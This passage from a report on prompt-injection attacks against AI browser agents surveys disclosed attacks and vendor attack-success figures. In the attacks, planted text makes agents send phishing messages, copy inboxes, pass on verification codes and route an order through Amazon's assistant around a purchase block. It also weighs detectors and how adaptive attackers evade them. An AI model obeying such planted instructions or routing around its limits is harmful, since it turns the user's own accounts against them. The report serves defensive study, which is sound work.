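For the last column, the researchers told each agent to do what the page instructed, which made the attack easier than a real injection. Claude, Comet and Gemini still refused. Leo, Copilot and Firefox's assistant didn't type into pages even when the user directly asked them to.

Every product read page text outside the visible part of the window. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in ordinary black text near the bottom of a long page, and the agent may read it before the user scrolls that far.

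A "no" in the table is weaker evidence than a "yes", because Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded what each agent did, and an agent might receive hidden text without mentioning it. Some answers also changed over time. In early trials, Atlas without agent mode sometimes included text from embedded frames in its summaries, but it did not in the main tests.

One product can also read different parts of the same page in different ways. In agent mode, Atlas could read a password shown as dots, which suggests it had access to the page's code. But it missed text scrolled out of view inside an embedded frame, so it apparently saw the frame only in a screenshot. Claude did the same with frames from other sites. Text hidden in an advertisement's code might therefore never reach these two agents, even though text hidden in the main page does.

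The browser's same-origin policy normally keeps a framed advertisement from reading the page around it, but an agent that reads both can carry information from one to the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas in agent mode. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the agent follows planted instructions to include the other site's content and type the summary into a form, which then submits itself to the attacker. The attack worked from the frame against the surrounding page and vice versa.

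Claude, Comet and Chrome with Gemini gave their agents the access this attack requires, but the researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them. They used simple injections and didn't try to develop sophisticated ones.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded to the findings in detail. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, according to the University of Washington's announcement. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research.

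Firefox's assistant was the safest product and also the most limited, since it received a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarize it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now.

### Attacks through calendars, social media and email

The security company Zenity has disclosed attacks that start from more ordinary requests. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (March 2026) reported that instructions in a calendar entry could make Comet send out files from the user's computer and expose a password vault. The vault attack required the user to have the 1Password extension installed and unlocked, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*. Zenity reported the problems in October 2025 and bypassed Perplexity's first fix in January, and more patches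 followed in February. 1Password also published an advisory and added protective settings.

In August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on at least five products at the Black Hat security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft Edge. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the attacks on Atlas and Claude. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click on anything malicious.

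In the attack on Atlas, the instructions were in a comment under a post on X. The user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the post. The comment sent Atlas to the attacker's page, which had further instructions. In one version, Atlas then opened WhatsApp and sent phishing messages to all the user's contacts. In another, it filled a basket on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. A restriction prevented Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

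In the attack on Claude in Chrome, the instructions were hidden as invisible text in an email, which Claude read when the user asked it to summarize their latest messages. Claude then ran code that looked harmless but loaded the attacker's script, and the script copied the inbox and shared the user's Google Drive files. Claude could also pass on verification codes that Slack and X sent by email, which let the attacker take over the user's accounts on both services.

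The email attack used the page's text and would probably fail against an agent that saw only screenshots.

Zenity told Anthropic about its findings in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label companies usually give to reports they don't intend to handle as bugs. OpenAI acknowledged a report in January. SecurityWeek wrote in August that both problems remained unpatched. OpenAI was closing Atlas that month, but its replacement, the ChatGPT desktop app, could have the same weakness if it reads and acts across accounts as Atlas did.

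In the conference talk *PleaseFix* (2026), Zenity's Michael Bargury argues that there is no simple bug to fix and that these are design choices protected mainly by the model's safety training. The argument is strong for the attack on Atlas, which used only the product's intended abilities to read a page, open another site and type. It is less convincing for the attack on Claude, because a browser agent could summarize emails without being able to run scripts in them. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from persuading companies that training isn't enough.

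Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks that stole data, but doesn't name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reports an attack on agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. BragJack works through a malicious browser extension, so the attacker needs much more access than it takes to post a comment.

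### Anthropic's measurements

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible but rarely show how often it works. Anthropic publishes attack success rates for its own agents. In November 2025, it tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work. The attacker adapted to the agent and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

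| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The improved safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with them did far better than Opus 4.5 without them. The original safeguards, which protected the extension's first users, blocked relatively few attacks.

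These are rates per attack, so an attacker who keeps trying has a better than 1.4% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, that figure would be about 76% after 100 attempts. The real figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the environments where the agent is weakest.

SuperAlign quotes Anthropic's later tests of computer use with Claude Opus 4.6, in which the attack success rate without safeguards rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. In one set of coding tasks, the rate was zero after 200 attempts, so a model's resistance in one kind of work is weak evidence of its resistance in another.

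Attacks succeeded much less often against newer models. On computer use, single attempts against Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.43% of the time, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results. In browser tests without safeguards, the attacker succeeded in 1 of 148 cases. The Decoder reported no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios.

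The difference between one success in 148 and none in 129 could easily be chance. Anthropic chose the 129 scenarios, so they are not a random sample of real attacks. Even if they were, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8%.

Anthropic also uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan that isn't limited to browsers. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark. Anthropic has since replaced that model too, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

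The improvement is too large to dismiss, and outside tests of newer models also show improvement. But the adaptive attacker in BrowseSafe++ still succeeded at least once in nearly a third of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5. The two results don't contradict each other, because Sonnet 5 is a different model from Opus 5 and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's own products. But they suggest that a vendor's result of zero depends partly on who designed the attacks.

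Another reason for caution is that Zenity reported an attack on Claude in Chrome within about two months of Anthropic's announcement that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Anthropic's automated attacker started from known approaches, while human researchers can keep inventing new ones. Nobody has published a success rate for Zenity's attack, so it might work nearly every time or only occasionally. It also might no longer work on Opus 5, even if Anthropic hasn't changed the extension.

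### What OpenAI, Google and Perplexity publish

The other companies publish less. VentureBeat compared their documents in early 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gives scores on prompt injection benchmarks, but doesn't separate browser results from those in other settings or show what happens when an attacker tries repeatedly. Google reports in its Gemini 3 card that the model resists injections better than its predecessors, but gives no attack success rates.

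When OpenAI launched Atlas, its security chief warned, in a statement that Willison quoted, that attackers might use injections to influence an agent's shopping or steal data from a user's email. In December 2025 the company conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent reports text and visual browsing separately, unlike Anthropic's browser results.

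Among these products, Comet has the longest record of public disclosures and the least published evidence about how often attacks succeed. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no testing by outsiders. The index also gave Comet its highest rating for autonomy because it acts without the approval steps that ChatGPT agent uses for sensitive actions.

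These figures can't be used to rank products. Even Anthropic's own figures aren't comparable with each other. Its 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is a rate per attack in a browser, while its 57.1% for Opus 4.6 is a rate after 200 attempts on a whole computer, so the gap doesn't mean that the newer model was 40 times as vulnerable. OpenAI's scores come from different attacks, and Google's claims are relative to older Gemini models.

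None of the published rates shows which places to put an injection are most dangerous. Anthropic reports separate rates for coding, computer use and browser use, but not for email, which someone would need when deciding whether to let Claude read theirs. The rates also don't separate text in the page's code from text in a screenshot, so they can't show whether a safeguard works on one but fails on the other.

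### Demonstrations and known harm

The victims in these disclosures were test accounts or hypothetical users. The credentials stolen in LayerX's experiment were in a harmless text file created for it, and neither Brave nor SecurityWeek's account of Zenity's work reports that a real person lost money or data.

Public records can blur the distinction between research and attacks. The OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes research, not an attack. It also credits BioShocking to both LayerX and the University of Washington, although the university's researchers ran a separate study.

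BrowseSafe++ and the survey by Khodayari and colleagues both found injections on real websites, but neither shows how many harmed someone.

The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring. An agent works inside the user's accounts, so a message it sends or a file it shares looks like something the user did. If someone's account were taken over after they asked an agent to summarize their inbox, they would probably suspect a stolen password first. The companies that run the agents could search their records for such cases, but outside researchers can't.

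## What detectors miss when they inspect only one channel

Defences from researchers are easier to examine than vendors' safeguards because their developers describe what each one receives.

A detector that receives only a screenshot cannot check where the button on a fake session-expired notice leads, because the address is only in the page's code. A detector that receives only text from the code can read the address, but it would miss an instruction written inside a product photo.

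| Defence | What it receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | Page code, user's task |
| WARD | User's task, screenshot, HTML | Agent's next action |
| DeAction | User's task, screenshot, proposed action, summary of earlier steps | Page code |
| PhantomLint | A document's text, and a picture of the place where it should appear | User's task, words inside images |
| Cognitive Firewall | Page code and styles, then the agent's plan | Words inside images |

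### Reading only the screenshot

In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that needs no large model. It checks a screenshot in three steps:

1. It measures how much the strength of edges varies across the image. If *g* is the size of the brightness change at each pixel, the score is the variance of *g*, or E[*g*²] − (E[*g*])². Large plain areas lower the score, and anything below 4,450 counts as suspicious.
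2. It runs character-recognition software on the screenshot and on a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can bring out faint text.
3. It searches the combined text for phrases that ask for a click or a password, invite the reader to open a link, or try to override instructions.

The first step assumes that pages with injections look smoother than ordinary pages. That may be true of a particular set of attacks, but smoothness and harm aren't necessarily related.

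SnapGuard detected 66% of malicious images on average across eight sets of attacks, and took 1.81 seconds per image. GPT-4o, when asked to look for injections, detected 55% and took 14.5 seconds. But SnapGuard flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o flagged almost none. If those false alarms were independent, a task with ten harmless screenshots would have a 78% chance of at least one.

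### Reading the page's code as well

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *WARD* that screenshot detectors miss attacks in HTML and text, while text detectors miss attacks in images. Their detector is a small model that receives the screenshot, the page's HTML and text, and the user's task. It decides whether the page contains an injection, where it is, and what the attacker wants. It runs alongside the agent, so it need not slow the agent down.

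The researchers trained WARD in three stages. They first used about 177,000 examples. Roughly half were harmless, and the rest had injections in the HTML, the screenshot or both. They then added attacks aimed at the detector, such as text telling it to report that the page is safe. In the last stage, a language model wrote new attacks, and the researchers retrained WARD on the ones that got past it.

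WARD detected every attack from EIA, VPI-Bench, WASP and the 2025 pop-up study, and raised false alarms on about 0.25% of steps in ordinary WebArena tasks. When the researchers let their attacking model make up to ten attempts per case, it got past one version of WARD in 3.1% of cases and the other in 5.6%. However, this attacker resembled the one that had helped train WARD.

### Checking the agent's next action

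A third kind of defence examines what the agent is about to do. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) built DeAction, which intercepts each action before the computer carries it out.

DeAction first uses a language model to quickly check the agent's proposed action, and allows it if it is plainly a normal step, such as opening the email program when the task is to send an email. Otherwise the model looks for planted instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action would do, predicts its consequences, and judges whether it serves the user's task. If DeAction rejects the action, it sends its explanation to the agent, which proposes another. This continues until DeAction accepts an action or reaches a retry limit.

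A check on the agent's actions can in principle stop an attack without recognizing the planted text. If the user only asked for the price of a television, the agent does not need to give a website permission to send notifications, however the request is worded.

The best version of DeAction caught 76.8% of the off-task actions in a set of 2,264 actions that people had labelled, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. Attacks caused only 56% of the off-task actions, and the rest were the agent's own mistakes or detours. In live tests, DeAction cut the attack success rate on RedTeamCUA by more than 90%. Ning and colleagues did not test attacks tailored to DeAction.

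### Comparing the code with the display

PhantomLint and the Cognitive Firewall look for text that an agent would receive but a person would not see. Murray's PhantomLint divides a document into short blocks and searches each for wording similar to any of ten known injection phrases. It then compares only the suspicious blocks with the displayed page and reports the suspicious words missing from it.

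This works regardless of how the attacker hid the text. PhantomLint found all the injections in 26 test documents that used nine hiding methods, and in 113 real documents. It wrongly flagged three of 3,257 accepted conference papers, a false alarm rate of 0.092%. But Murray had found many of the real documents by searching for phrases much like those on PhantomLint's list, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch differently worded injections.

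On web pages, PhantomLint examines only ordinary text, so it would miss an instruction in an `aria-label` or an image's alt text. It also took 44 to 68 seconds per document on average, which is too slow for an agent that reads a new page every few seconds.

Lan and Kaul's Cognitive Firewall has three layers. The first reads the page's code and styles inside the browser and blocks text that is almost transparent, tiny or positioned off-screen. A language model then checks the remaining text for manipulation and plans the agent's actions. Finally, fixed rules reject requests to websites outside an approved list, or requests to change something when the user only asked for information.

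The first layer alone stopped 13.1% of all attacks. It did poorly even on the type it was meant to catch, blocking only 89 samples when the test set contained about 240 attacks that hid text with styles. With two layers, 39.2% of attacks still succeeded, and with all three, 0.88% did. Much of the protection therefore came from restricting what the agent could do, regardless of what it had read. But the system also blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks, and an approved list is hard to maintain for someone who wants an agent to browse freely.

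*SPIDES* (2026) also replaces detection with fixed rules. It uses information-flow control, which tracks where information came from and limits what the agent may do with it. Its tests used synthetic attacks on locally hosted websites.

### Detectors depend on explicit instructions

In WAInjectBench, Liu and colleagues tested text-based and image-based detectors on the same attacks. For each type, the table shows the percentage of malicious samples that at least one of the five detectors flagged.

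| Attack | Text detectors | Image detectors |
|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench | 98.3 (pop-ups), 71.0 (messages) | 95.2 |
| EIA, with explicit instructions | 100 | 84.1 |
| EIA, without explicit instructions | 0 | Not applicable |
| WASP posts | 60.7 | 100 |
| Pop-ups from the 2025 study | 1.4 | 84.7 |
| Altered product photos | 40.4 (captions with explicit instructions), 8.3 (without) | 28.9 (photo), 12.0 (whole page) |
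| WebInject's pixel changes | Not applicable | 12.8 |

Detectors of both types mostly did well when the attacker's request was explicit, and badly when it was missing or when the attack consisted of tiny pixel changes. The exception is the 2025 pop-ups, which do tell the agent to click, but Liu and colleagues think the surrounding text obscured the instruction. The pop-ups were conspicuous in a screenshot.

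PromptArmor, one of the best text detectors in the study, asks a language model whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. Its detection rate fell from 70.2% to 35.7% when the researchers rewrote the WASP posts to remove explicit instructions. The test didn't measure whether the rewritten posts still fooled agents, so they might also have been less effective as attacks.

Using all the detectors together increases false alarms. The five text detectors flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and project issues, but the pages in that set contained an average of 6.7 such items. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page would be 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7, or about 15.5%. The image detectors flagged 16.8% of harmless screenshots.

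A detector's score also depends on the form in which it receives the attack. When Liu and colleagues gave PromptArmor short passages, it flagged 95.6% of VPI-Bench's pop-up texts and 0.9% of the 2025 pop-ups. In Cao and colleagues' tests, it flagged 7.5% and 87.9%, respectively. The 87.9% doesn't show successful detection, because PromptArmor flagged harmless pages in that set just as often. The two teams may have configured PromptArmor differently, but a detection rate clearly depends on more than the detector.

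### Ordinary-looking notices

The words in AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups don't reveal the attacker's purpose. Zhang and colleagues tested each defence first against fixed pages, then against an adaptive attacker. The table gives Compromise, the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the attacker's final action before any alarm.

| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed | Browser-use agent, adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adaptive |
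|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | Not tested | 92.0 | Not tested |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| DeAction | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| Examples of safe reasoning in the prompt | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
| VPI-Bench's warning in the prompt | 89.4 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 99.1 |

Compromise under adaptive attack averaged 91.99% for the browser-use agent and 91.87% for the computer-use agent across all defences tested. These averages make adaptation look more important than it was for most defences. Compromise already averaged about 81% and 78% on the fixed pages, and three detectors from WAInjectBench never raised an alarm on those pages.

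On VPI-Bench's openly harmful pop-ups, SnapGuard, WARD and DeAction each reduced the same browser-use agent's Compromise to zero. WARD's failure on the ordinary-looking notices is the most instructive, because WARD can read page code as well as screenshots. A detector that receives a link's address still has to recognize that the address is wrong for that site, which is hard because many legitimate sites send visitors to another domain to sign in.

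SnapGuard's good result on the fixed pages was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from the smoothness check, and plain borders in the browser-use agent's screenshots pushed most pages below its threshold. With the computer-use agent, SnapGuard usually raised the alarm only after the agent had reached the attacker's sparse sign-in or permission page. Genuine sign-in pages can be just as sparse, but the test's harmless pages didn't include any, so the test couldn't reveal whether SnapGuard would flag them by mistake.

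DeAction worked best when the action itself looked unnecessary. Under adaptive attack, the browser-use agent granted the attacker's permission request in 43.3% of runs, well below the overall attack success rate of 74.1% with DeAction. DeAction was less likely to flag the agent typing into a sign-in form.

The adaptive rates aren't upper limits. A small open model wrote the revisions, and a better attacker or more attempts might have raised them.

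### The cost of catching more

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the larger version of WARD on their attack pages. The compromise rate fell to 0% for both agents, but the detector began to flag harmless pop-ups. They tested for these false alarms on harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench and on copies of their own pages that had genuine notices and no malicious link.

| False alarms (%) | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
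|---|---|---|
| Harmless notices, computer-use agent | 1.1 | 38.9 |
| Harmless notices, browser-use agent | 1.1 | 76.7 |
| Harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups, computer-use agent | 0 | 45.6 |
| Harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups, browser-use agent | 0 | 42.1 |

The retrained detector seems to have learned partly to recognize pop-ups in general. The researchers apparently trained and tested it on the same attack pages, and they report no adaptive attack against it, so the 0% is weak evidence of lasting protection.

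Even without retraining, DeAction raised false alarms on pages with no attack. It raised an alarm in 43 of 60 browser-use runs on clean pages or pages with an ordinary cookie banner, and in 5 of 60 runs with the computer-use agent. None of the other detectors raised an alarm on these pages.

These figures probably understate how well DeAction works as designed. Zhang and colleagues ran it on an open model with about 8 billion parameters, smaller than any in Ning and colleagues' comparison. They also ended each run at the first alarm, whereas DeAction normally gives the agent another chance. Even so, a guard that flags most harmless tasks would cause delays, and users might switch it off.

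### A near-perfect score for the wrong reason

Another approach is to look for signs of an injection inside the agent's model. A hidden-state probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes a page. If the probe could recognize an attack, it might raise an alarm before the model chose an action.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained such probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, using 80 recorded tasks from Mind2Web. They placed injections in a visible banner, the accessibility tree or a tool's output. They measured the probes' performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen attacked step higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

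The probe's AUC was 0.998 for visible banners, 0.705 for the accessibility tree and 0.771 for tool output. The researchers then replaced the words in the banner with gibberish, keeping its position, size, font and colour. The probe distinguished these harmless banners from clean pages with the same AUC of 0.998. When it had to tell malicious banners from gibberish ones, its AUC was 0.489, about the same as guessing.

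The probe had therefore learned mostly to detect a banner with text on it. It may also have learned something about meaning, because it partly distinguished the malicious banners from ones with harmless instructions (AUC 0.718). But that comparison used only five harmless instructions, and the whole test set contained 20 attacked steps.

The text results had a different flaw. Adding the injection made every attacked prompt longer than its clean copy. A classifier given only four facts, including this difference in length, scored a perfect 1.000 on both kinds of text. It would be useless in practice, because a real agent has no clean copy to compare with, but its score shows that a detector could pass the test without understanding the text. When the researchers inserted harmless text of similar length, the probe usually scored it higher than the malicious text.

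The probe also did not transfer between channels. When trained on text injections and tested on visible banners, it scored 0.512. Li and colleagues studied only one model in detail, and they measured whether an injection was present, not whether it would have succeeded. Their controls would be useful for other detectors too, because a detector trained on pages with and without pop-ups can get a high score by detecting pop-ups rather than injections.

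### Tests of deployed defences

AdaptiveVPI's agents all ran on small open models. Switching to another of these models while keeping the same defence gave little protection. On pages that had successfully attacked the first model, Compromise stayed above 80% in all 42 combinations of model, agent type and defence. But a stronger agent might refuse to type a password even if no detector flagged the page.

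Stronger models can also serve as detectors. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 recognized 85.0% of VPI-Bench's attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized 95.4%. On the researchers' own test set, where half the pages were malicious, about one in seven of Sonnet's alarms was false. That share would be much larger on the real web, where almost all pages are harmless. AdaptiveVPI's notices would be a harder test, but its published results don't include these models.

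Anthropic's measurements with and without safeguards come closest to testing deployed detectors, but they don't separate results by channel. BrowseSafe++ dates each injection by when a production system detected it, so a detector can be tested on attacks that appeared after its training. But such a collection would lack the injections that the production system never detected, which are the ones that would reveal that system's blind spots.
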